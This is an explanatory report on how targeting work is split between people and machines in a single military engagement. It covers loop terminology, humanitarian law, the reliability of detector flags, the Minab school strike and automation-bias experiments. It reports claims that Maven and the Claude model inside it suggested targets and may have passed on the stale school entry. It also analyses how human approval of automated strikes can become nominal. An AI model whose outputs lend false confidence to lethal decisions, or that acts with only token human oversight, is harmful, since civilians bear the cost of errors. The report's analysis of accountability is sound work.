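# Where autonomy begins within a single engagement, and who is accountable for it

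## What an engagement is and what accountability means

An engagement is one use of force against a target, from the search for the target to the effect on it. Machines have carried out parts of that work for decades. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters by the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Software can now do far more. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that militaries are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into decisions about which target to choose, what kind of force to use, and how much weight to give likely civilian harm.

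An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both define it in nearly those words. With many other weapons, software does some of this work and people do the rest, so who is accountable for a wrongful strike depends partly on how the work is divided. Companies that build AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by taking actions through software tools, face a similar problem when they decide which actions need a person's approval.

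### One engagement, stage by stage

In a hypothetical case, a patrol reports three enemy armoured vehicles on a valley road, and a commander sends an armed drone with three missiles to find and destroy them.

| Time | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The patrol reports the vehicles, heading north | Before the engagement |
| 14:10 | The commander orders the attack, limited to ten kilometres of the road and to the time before 15:00 | Before the engagement |
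| 14:25 | The drone reaches the road and its cameras pick up five moving objects | Search |
| 14:28 | Three of the five turn out to be the armoured vehicles; the others are a farm lorry and a bus | Identification |
| 14:31 | The commander, or the drone's software, settles on firing at the three | Commitment |
| 14:32 | The missiles close on the vehicles in the last seconds of flight | Terminal guidance |
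| 14:40 | The drone's cameras show two wrecks and one damaged vehicle | After the engagement |

Search is the stage at which sensors scan an area for objects that might be targets. A soldier can do it by watching a video feed, and image-recognition software can do it by flagging anything warm and moving. Either way, the result is a list of candidates that can still include things that aren't targets, such as a civilian bus.

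Identification is the judgment of whether a detected object is something the force may attack. An analyst might compare outlines and check where friendly units are. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, might match each shape to a stored pattern.

Commitment is the decision to use force against a given target. It differs from identification, because a vehicle can be exactly what a patrol reported and still be too close to a bus to attack. A commander can make the decision on the spot, or programmers can set conditions in advance and have the software release missiles once its sensors register that those conditions hold.

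Terminal guidance is the steering of a weapon onto its target in the last part of its flight, after commitment. An operator can do this through a wire or by holding a laser on the target, or the missile's own seeker can do it.

If either a person or a machine performs each of the four stages, there are sixteen ways to divide the work, not counting cases where they share a stage.

### The same afternoon in American doctrine

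US forces divide the sequence into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) calls these steps the kill chain and places them under "dynamic targeting", the procedure for targets, such as the convoy, that turn up too late for the regular plan.

The joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), lists the inputs and outputs of each step. The find step corresponds to search and produces a set of potential targets, though staff may also discard a detection or put it on the no-strike list. The fix step contains identification. Operators focus sensors on the object until they have its precise location and a "positive identification", meaning one based on observed characteristics such as its appearance or electronic emissions. Commitment falls in the target step, where staff check the object against the commander's guidance,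 the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own limits on when it may shoot), estimate collateral damage and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority approves the strike. The engage step begins with the order to fire and includes terminal guidance. The track step has no counterpart among the four stages because it runs alongside them, from the first firm fix until the effect on the target is known.

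The boundaries between steps are looser in practice than a list suggests. Under *JP 3-60*, the force keeps characterising the target throughout the engagement, in case something changes that would affect the decision. Steps can also repeat: if the sensors lose the target, the force will probably have to fix it again and perhaps find it again. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, machines are redoing an identification that people had already made. If the second identification is wrong, it is unclear whether or how command responsibility would apply to the commander who approved the first.

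The four-stage division leaves out everything before 14:25 in the convoy case, when people make many of their decisions. Commanders set priorities and say how much risk they will accept, planners assign weapons to targets, and somebody writes the rules that the software will apply. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* illustrates this with naval and anti-tank mines. Programmers define the signature that sets the mine off, and the mine then selects and engages targets with no operator. The article counts defining, selecting and engaging as three functions, so it calls such mines "two-thirds autonomous". The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* draws a similar line between a "policy loop", in which people define the rules that a weapon mechanically follows, and a "firing loop". A drone that performed all four stages over the valley would still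 be working within choices that people had made.

In the assessment that follows, staff confirm the hits, estimate the damage and may recommend another strike, so the damaged third vehicle could become the target of a second engagement.

The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that the new version opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets. The U.S. Air Force reissued its own targeting publication on 1 May with 50 revised definitions from the joint text, according to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). The wording of individual steps may therefore differ from the 2018 edition.

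### In, on and out of the loop

Officials tend to describe the human part in all this with a different image, the loop. The phrase goes back at least to 1965, when, as DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, recounts, a review of AI for the US space agency NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch supplied versions for weapons in 2012:

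- A human is in the loop if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
- A human is on the loop if the weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- A human is out of the loop if the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs these labels with the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons: semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous.

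Which label fits depends on what one counts as the loop. A British training card for defence project teams, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and launches. The missile flies to a pre-determined volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates the intercept. The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but nobody is if it is the missile's flight to the target. Describing the engagement by stages removes this ambiguity. The pilot identifies the aircraft and commits to the attack, and the missile handles terminal guidance.

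The label can also change while the hardware stays the same. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can execute an entire mission cycle, as having an "operator on the loop". Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on whether to engage, which would put the operator in the loop. The two descriptions differ in who commits to the engagement, and the user's procedures can determine that as well as the engineers' design can.

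The phrase "human in the loop" has another fault, which bears more directly on responsibility. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to drop it, objects that it sets no threshold for the quality of human involvement. The phrase applies both to a commander who watches the valley road for six minutes and works out which shapes are the armoured vehicles, and to one who sees three boxes that software has drawn on a screen and presses a key. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

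DiNapoli allows that loops may be useful for describing isolated, well-defined decision cycles. That suggests a modest fix, attaching the label "in the loop" to a specific stage. "A person is in the loop at commitment, and software identifies the target" is clumsier than "in the loop" alone, but it makes clear what the machine does.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose that one of the three missiles hits the bus. "Who is responsible?" could then mean several things.

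Causal responsibility belongs to anything that helped cause the outcome, whether a person or a faulty seeker. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which ordinarily requires that they could have foreseen the harm and acted otherwise. Legal liability exists where the law allows a court or another authority to punish someone or make them pay. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify what was done, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For the drone's commander, the forum could be a superior officer, a court martial or a parliamentary inquiry.

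The cause of a harm, the person to blame for it and the person who must account for it are not always the same. If a hidden defect sends a missile astray and it kills people, the missile caused the deaths, but perhaps nobody deserves blame for them. The commander may still have to explain and justify the strike to an investigation, which the missile cannot do.

The states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which diplomats discuss autonomous weapons, have endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that the consensus goes no further. Even those who favour requiring "meaningful human control", DiNapoli's preferred replacement for the loop, have not settled what it would involve.

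### Three rules for any attack

A forum examining the strike on the bus would judge it under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, IHL applies to AI as it does to every other means of warfare, and humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Three IHL rules matter most for autonomous weapons, and their standard text is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

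**Distinction** requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The armoured vehicles meet that test, but on the facts given the bus does not.

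**Proportionality** forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker should expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule compares the harm and advantage expected at the time of the decision, so a terrible result does not by itself prove a breach. Software can estimate how far fragments will fly, but the value of stopping three vehicles that afternoon depends on what the commander is trying to achieve.

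**Precautions in attack** require constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

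Distinction applies mainly to identification, and proportionality mainly to commitment. The duty to take precautions applies from the order at 14:10 until the last moment when anyone could still divert a missile.

### Four questions to put to any set of rules

Armed forces, humanitarian bodies and software companies have all written rules for dividing work between people and machines. Four questions test whether such rules leave somebody answerable:

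1. Which decision must a person make?
2. What limits the machine's choice?
3. Can the person know enough and intervene in time?
4. Does a record show who decided what?

A rule that a person must approve every strike puts a person at the commitment step but leaves open who identifies the target, so a framework has to specify which decision it reserves for a person.

Limits matter because two drones with identical software can have very different amounts of discretion. One may be allowed to attack only three reported vehicles on ten kilometres of road within 35 minutes, while another may attack any armoured vehicle in the valley until nightfall. The second drone's commander has left it to make many of the choices that the first drone's commander made in advance.

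Knowledge and time are harder to establish from a rulebook. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that US forces, with the help of AI, fired more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours of recent operations against Iran. That is roughly one target every three minutes, but the time spent on each can't be worked out from this rate, since many staffs can work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets long before. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the same outlet that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Telling the two apart at such a pace would require knowing what the people who signed off on each strike saw and whether they had time to refuse, because their signatures alone would not show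 this.

Engagements used to leave records almost automatically, because people had to pass messages to one another. *JP 3-60* requires that those carrying out an engagement receive and understand the order for it. It also allows for a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons to complete the first five steps with a much shorter approval process. People then exchange fewer messages, and unless the designers have built in a log, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the bus was misidentified or a missile strayed from a correctly chosen vehicle. The inquiry would turn to the analyst, or to the people who built and fielded the classifier, if the bus was misidentified, and to the makers and maintainers of the seeker if the missile strayed.

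## Searching for and identifying a target

Before a machine can search, someone has to decide where it looks, for how long, and for what. In the convoy case, the commander's 14:10 order was limited to ten kilometres of road and the period before 15:00. The drone's target profile determines what it looks for. This profile is a generalised description, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radio signal, that the drone's software compares with sensor data.

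Each of these settings affects who the attack can reach. A bus driver who enters the valley at 16:00 is safe under the commander's order, because the drone has stopped searching by then. If the order ran until nightfall, the driver would pass beneath its cameras. Similarly, the farm lorry doesn't fit the profile "tracked vehicle with a turret", but it does fit "any warm vehicle longer than five metres". Whoever chose the wider profile decided that the farmer could be struck, even without singling the farmer out.

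The people who make these choices may never meet. The commander sets the search area and hours on the day, but engineers may have built the target profile and set its match threshold years earlier. The threshold is how closely an object must resemble the profile before the software reports a match. A lower threshold detects more tanks under camouflage nets, but it also mistakes more lorries for tanks. A commander who doesn't know the threshold has left part of the decision to engineers who know nothing about the area being searched.

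A badly drawn search mostly wastes time if an analyst will review the list of candidates. It matters more if the same machine goes on to identify and attack targets, because the last decisions a person makes about who gets hit are then the search area, its duration and the target profile.

Searching for targets is also a poor way to find reasons not to attack. A profile for armoured vehicles contains nothing about a family sheltering behind one, so someone has to look for the family separately. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks this second search gets little attention. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so their AI tools don't have them.

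### Classification and legal status

Identifying a target involves classifying the object, for example as a tank, and judging whether the force may lawfully attack it now. The object's legal status can change within minutes, even though its classification stays the same.

Under the law, the second judgment depends on when it is made. Additional Protocol I ties its test for a military objective to "the circumstances ruling at the time", and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that this phrase requires a fresh assessment of the object's status. An object can meet the test through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by its nature, so its shape is strong evidence. Most other things qualify only through how someone is using them or intends to use them, and a photograph may not show either.

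Suppose the bus in the valley picked up a dozen soldiers at 13:50 and dropped them at a checkpoint ten minutes later. While they were aboard, the bus was serving a military use and could have been a lawful target, subject to the proportionality rule if civilians were also aboard. At 14:28 it is carrying farm workers and is a civilian object again, unless there is evidence that the soldiers mean to reuse it. In case of doubt, the Protocol presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian. An image classifier would correctly label it "bus" both times. A patrol's accurate report at 13:55 of "a bus carrying troops" would be dangerously wrong by 14:28.

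Article 41 of the Protocol protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. If the crew of an armoured vehicle climb out with their hands up, the drone may no longer attack them, although the vehicle remains a military objective. Software that identifies targets by matching hulls and turrets would not detect this change. Retreating soldiers have no such protection, and from above a retreat and a surrender can look much alike for the first few seconds.

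The same article protects a person too badly wounded to defend themselves, which is even harder to recognise. A soldier lying motionless in a ditch might be that badly wounded, asleep or taking cover, and the law allows an attack on a sleeping soldier. A wounded soldier who keeps firing is also a lawful target. To tell these cases apart, an observer may need to have seen what happened a minute earlier, or to wait to see what the soldier does next.

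A machine might still help determine legal status. Software that had tracked the bus continuously since 13:50 might be a better guide to whether the soldiers had got off than a staff officer's old report. But a match with a profile does not contain this information, so a weapon that attacks on a match relies on someone having judged in advance that the match will be enough. That judgment is safest where an object's classification nearly always indicates its legal status, as with warships and air-defence radars. This is one reason the ICRC wants to limit what a profile may describe.

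### How often a flag is right

Even classification is less reliable than the usual figures suggest. Imagine 1,000 vehicles in a search area, of which 20 are targets. A detector finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. Those rates sound good, and they produce the following result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other vehicles | 49 | 931 | 980 |
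| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Of the 68 flags, 19 are right, which is 28%. The detector makes few mistakes per vehicle, but there are 49 times as many other vehicles as targets, so a small share of the large group outnumbers nearly all of the small one. In general, if *d* is the share of targets that the detector finds, *f* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, and *p* the share of all vehicles that are targets (the base rate), then:

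share of flags that are right = (*d* × *p*) ÷ (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this detector as 95% accurate, since it classifies 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. By the same measure, a detector that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. An operator who hears "95% accurate" and takes each flag to be 95% certain has confused the share of vehicles classified correctly with the share of flags that are correct. Someone who fired on every flag would hit 19 right vehicles and 49 wrong ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% for nine in ten flags to be correct in the same traffic.

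The same detector's flags are far more reliable when targets make up a larger share of the vehicles. If 20 of 40 vehicles are targets, it flags 19 of them and one other vehicle, so 95% of its flags are right. The reliability of a flag therefore depends partly on where and when the search takes place, which the commander controls. Under the order in the convoy case, the drone would encounter three targets and two civilian vehicles, and about 97% of its flags would be right on average. If the commander had instead allowed 100 kilometres of road and ten times as long, and traffic had been equally heavy throughout, the drone would have encountered around 200 civilian vehicles and still only three targets. With the same software, only about 22% of its flags would have been right.

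The makers of a detector and the person who relies on it therefore each have to know something different. The makers can measure its detection and false-alarm rates and can fairly answer for them, although the rates may be worse in dust or at dusk than on the test range. They can't know how many of the vehicles in a given valley will be targets. The person relying on a flag has to estimate that, at least roughly. Without the estimate, that person can't tell whether the flag is nearly conclusive or, as at 28%, probably wrong but still a reason to take a closer look.

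A second sensor helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same rates, it would confirm 18 of the 19 real targets and only two or three of the 49 false alarms, so almost nine in ten of the vehicles flagged twice would be targets. The second check adds almost nothing if both sensors are fooled by the same thing, such as a lorry with a long pipe on its roof. A human check also depends on what the person can see that the machine could not.

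All of these percentages concern classification alone. Some of the 19 correctly flagged tanks might have crews who are trying to surrender.

### Harpy, Kargu-2 and V2U

Several weapons already search for and identify targets on their own, or may have done so. The clearest case is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The Harpy homes in on radar emissions, and Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

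Its profile is narrow. Farm lorries and buses don't transmit radar signals, so most of the false alarms in the example above could not occur. But airports and merchant ships do have radars, and someone has to make sure that the profile distinguishes their signals from those of an air-defence battery. The signal also carries no information about the battery's surroundings, so it would not change if the crew parked the battery beside a clinic after the planners chose the area.

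Some analysts and the Turkish company STM disagree about whether STM's small attack drone, the Kargu-2, identified targets by itself in Libya's civil war. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's possible use there as an autonomous weapon. According to Just Security, Libyan government forces used it to identify and engage logistics convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection between the operator and the drone, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. STM disputes this, maintaining that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish.

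A drone that strikes without a connection has not necessarily chosen its own target. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal. An operator in Libya might likewise have chosen a convoy before the link dropped, or might have sent the drone to an area and left it to find a convoy itself. An outsider would need a log from the drone or its control station to tell which happened. If the software did choose among retreating fighters, it also had to deal with any who were surrendering.

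Accounts differ on what Russia's V2U can do. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition. According to Just Security, the V2U can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets where jamming has cut off radio control. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes the V2U as "fully autonomous" and Russia as already fielding such systems, but also states that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest.

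Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of autonomy. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets once activated. CSIS's requires a machine that receives a goal and then plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. A drone could therefore meet the Pentagon's definition but not CSIS's. The strongest claims also come from Ukrainian intelligence, which has good access to wreckage but an obvious interest in how the drone is portrayed. Neither account gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so even if the V2U does pick its own targets, readers can't tell how often it picks correctly.

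### The school in Minab

The gravest recent failure to identify a target correctly was a cruise missile strike on a fixed site. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, the strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in the southern city of Minab during morning lessons. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to the count O'Connor gave in November. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Some earlier counts were 165 or more.

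The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public account relies on satellite images, missile fragments, and officials, most of them anonymous. This evidence supports some parts of that account much better than others.

There is strong physical evidence that the building had become a school. It once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Navy, part of which was still in use next door. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base from 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). According to Just Security, the site also gained three public entrances and lost its watchtowers, and it had blue and pink walls and a sports pitch marked out on the tarmac. People are visible in front of the school in images from 1 December 2025 analysed by Amnesty International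 (2026). The school may have kept some affiliation with the IRGC Navy, but that alone would not make a building full of pupils a military objective.

The evidence that the missile was American is also strong. Munitions experts who examined images of the fragments found them consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate that missile. US officials told several news organisations that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion.

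Those officials also blamed outdated data, and later reporting is consistent with their account and adds detail. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to US Central Command, the regional headquarters, still listed the building as part of the naval base. Officers at Central Command reportedly produced coordinates from that entry without checking it against current imagery. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery they relied on was seven years old.

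The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made a different kind of mistake in 1988, when they misidentified an Iranian airliner as a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. At Minab, the missiles hit the building that the planners had chosen, and the database entry describing it had once been correct, but the building's legal status had since changed. A target database stores a conclusion about a place's legal status as if that status were as permanent as its latitude. The label on the bus in the valley went out of date in ten minutes and the label on the school in a year or two, but both were useless without a date and someone required to check them again.

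An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. Kaine (2026), a US senator writing to the defence secretary in July, complained that the department had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. These reviews resemble the second sensor that shares the faults of the first, because a reviewer who consults the same stale file will agree with it every time.

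Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays that the warnings were built into the platform staff use to develop targets, and called for someone to verify the old intelligence again. Two of the sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, according to the CNN story carried by KEYT.

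If the sources are right, the alerts matter more for accountability than the analyst's note. The note identified the error, but the people approving strikes apparently never saw it. The alerts did not mention a school, but they showed that nobody had checked the entries recently, and commanders who override such a warning know that the identification may be out of date. The alerts also weaken an earlier defence of the reviewers, because a warning that information is old is a reason to doubt it. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign said that people checking the target against old information could hardly have suspected that the site was anything but military.

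The evidence for claims about AI is much weaker. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials have confirmed the Pentagon relied on Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to identify high-priority targets in the campaign as a whole. Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, did. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

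Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike on the school, which probably resulted from ordinary human error. Sources who spoke to Albergotti agreed. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance from a list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. But EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target, and O'Connor mentions media reports that list over-reliance on AI among the causes.

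These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "recommended" could describe two different events. Maven may have taken in the DIA's old entry and passed it on, perhaps with a priority and a suggested weapon attached. In that case, Just Security argues, the software did not create the error but may have given it a "false aura of analytical confidence". Alternatively, the software may have analysed recent images and mistaken a school for a military building, in which case it would have misidentified the target itself. The reporting fits the first possibility better, since it repeatedly traces the error to old data, but only the Pentagon's inquiry could rule out the second.

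Software might even have prevented the strike. According to Albergotti, reviewers check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack and can send a doubtful one for computer analysis that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested this analysis for the school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such checking is a sensible job for a machine, because noticing that a wall has appeared since the last photograph is classification, and a person can then find out what the wall means.

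Such checks matter more as the target list gets longer. According to O'Connor's figures, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. If 1% of the entries had been out of date, they would have struck ten wrong sites on the first day and 130 over the month.

Many people share responsibility for the Minab entry, whatever role Maven played. The DIA kept the record, an analyst doubted it, officers at Central Command drew up the coordinates, and commanders approved the strike. Just Security holds that the targeting officers, the lawyers and the approving commander all share the duty to verify with the agency that supplied the data. A shared duty is difficult to enforce unless someone recorded who last confirmed the entry, when, and from which image. In his letter, Kaine asked the defence secretary what formal procedure exists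 for reviewing a target after an analyst questions it, and why the school stayed on the list for years after one did.

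## The decision to commit, and when human approval counts

Several people approved the strike before the missile hit the school in Minab, but a person can approve a strike without deciding much. Something else may have already determined whether the strike will happen, or the person may have no way to judge what to approve.

Commitment is the decision after which a weapon will strike a given target unless someone or something stops it. An analyst can find it in an engagement by checking at each moment whether the weapon would strike this target if every person and machine involved did only what they had already been told to do. At commitment, the answer changes from no to yes.

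Three other acts are easy to mistake for the decision to commit. One is selecting a target. If an analyst marks the three armoured vehicles at 14:28 and the commander then leaves the room without giving an order, no one attacks the vehicles.

The commitment to attack usually comes before anyone presses the firing key. If a commander says "fire" and an operator presses the key five seconds later, the operator launches the missile, but the commander had already committed to the attack by giving the order. If the commander had instead said "fire if you're sure it's them", the operator would commit to the attack by pressing the key.

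Failing to veto is a different case. If the drone's software announces that it will fire in ten seconds unless the operator cancels, the answer to the test is yes from the start of the countdown. An operator who lets it run out has therefore not made the commitment, but may well be to blame for letting the attack go ahead. Silence is also poor evidence that the operator considered the attack, because an operator who studied the picture for ten seconds leaves the same record as one who was distracted.

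### Approve, cancel, or activate and leave

The test gives different answers for three common ways of placing a person in the engagement.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Who or what commits to the individual target |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | No attack | The person |
| A person may cancel within seconds | Attack | The software |
| A person activates the weapon and leaves | Attack on whatever fits the profile | The software, unless only one target was possible |

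The American Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, can work in either of the first two ways. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, explains that in semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The Navy's Aegis system has a similar pair of settings, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The operator may see the same radar picture in both modes. But if the operator faints or a cable fails, a system in semi-automatic mode will not fire at the aircraft on the screen, while one in automatic mode will, unless engineers have made it hold fire when it loses contact with its operator.

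The third arrangement is harder to classify, because a person can activate a weapon and leave while still committing to a particular target. A crew does this when it launches a cruise missile at the coordinates of one building. In the convoy case, the commander's 14:10 order is a commitment to a rule for choosing targets, not to striking any particular object on the road. The software applies that rule twenty minutes later, and it could match the bus to its profile. The narrower the rule, the closer activation comes to a commitment to known targets.

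Just Security reports that the operator's final say over each attack by Anduril's Altius drones depends partly on the user's procedures, so the drones can apparently run in more than one of these ways. If the user stopped requiring the operator's consent but kept the operator watching, the operator would have only a veto. If nobody watched, the drone would be a weapon that someone activates and leaves.

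Changing whether a drone needs human approval to engage may take very little work. Anduril's drones run on software called Lattice, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a simulated mission in which the software requested an engineer's permission to intercept an approaching aircraft. Mission planners can require this approval on the same interface where they draw the patrol area and pick formations. An investigator who wants to know who committed to a strike would therefore need the mission settings and the name of whoever chose them, as well as the drone's specifications.

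Marketing language is little help in telling whether a human must approve an attack or can only veto it. Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury's History-Making Flight and What Comes Next* quotes a company speaker answering an audience member who asked how Anduril would keep autonomous fighters from attacking friendly aircraft. The speaker promised a "human on the loop" who could make final decisions on targets. That is close to approval, though "on the loop" usually refers to a veto. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, which makes Patriot, has advertised "man-in-the-loop" override. An override is a veto, though "in the loop" usually means that a human must approve.

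### What an approver needs

For approval to be a real decision, the approver needs:

- enough time to examine the case
- information that does not come from the same source as the recommendation
- an understanding of how the system fails and what the approval will set in motion
- real freedom to refuse

Time is the most disputed condition, and the best-known dispute concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army replied that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists, that its information systems were tools for analysts, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

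Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. The accounts differ partly because the army described its rules, while the officers described their habits. Timestamps showing when a reviewer opened and approved each file would establish how long the reviews took, but not whether they were adequate. Twenty seconds may be enough to see that a vehicle has a turret, but nobody can establish in that time that a man belongs to an armed group. If commanders had already accepted that a certain share of the names would be wrong, their choice of that share mattered more than anything a reviewer could do in 20 seconds.

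### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Even with time to spare, people may rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants, which psychologists call automation bias. The opposite error, relying on it too little, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for both in 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by practising on five pictures with feedback. They then judged ten more, with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers they received a second opinion and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether this opinion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in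 testing, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI and had used it least. It rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

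The pattern is plausible, but changing one's answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, barely better than chance. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. These rates therefore measure how much people relied on the AI, and only some of that reliance was excessive.

A newer experiment comes closer to measuring how often people follow wrong AI advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They examined the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. The advice was wrong in about half of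 the rounds, so when it was wrong, cadets followed it around 8% of the time and civilians around 18%.

The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the civilians changed theirs about equally often for both.

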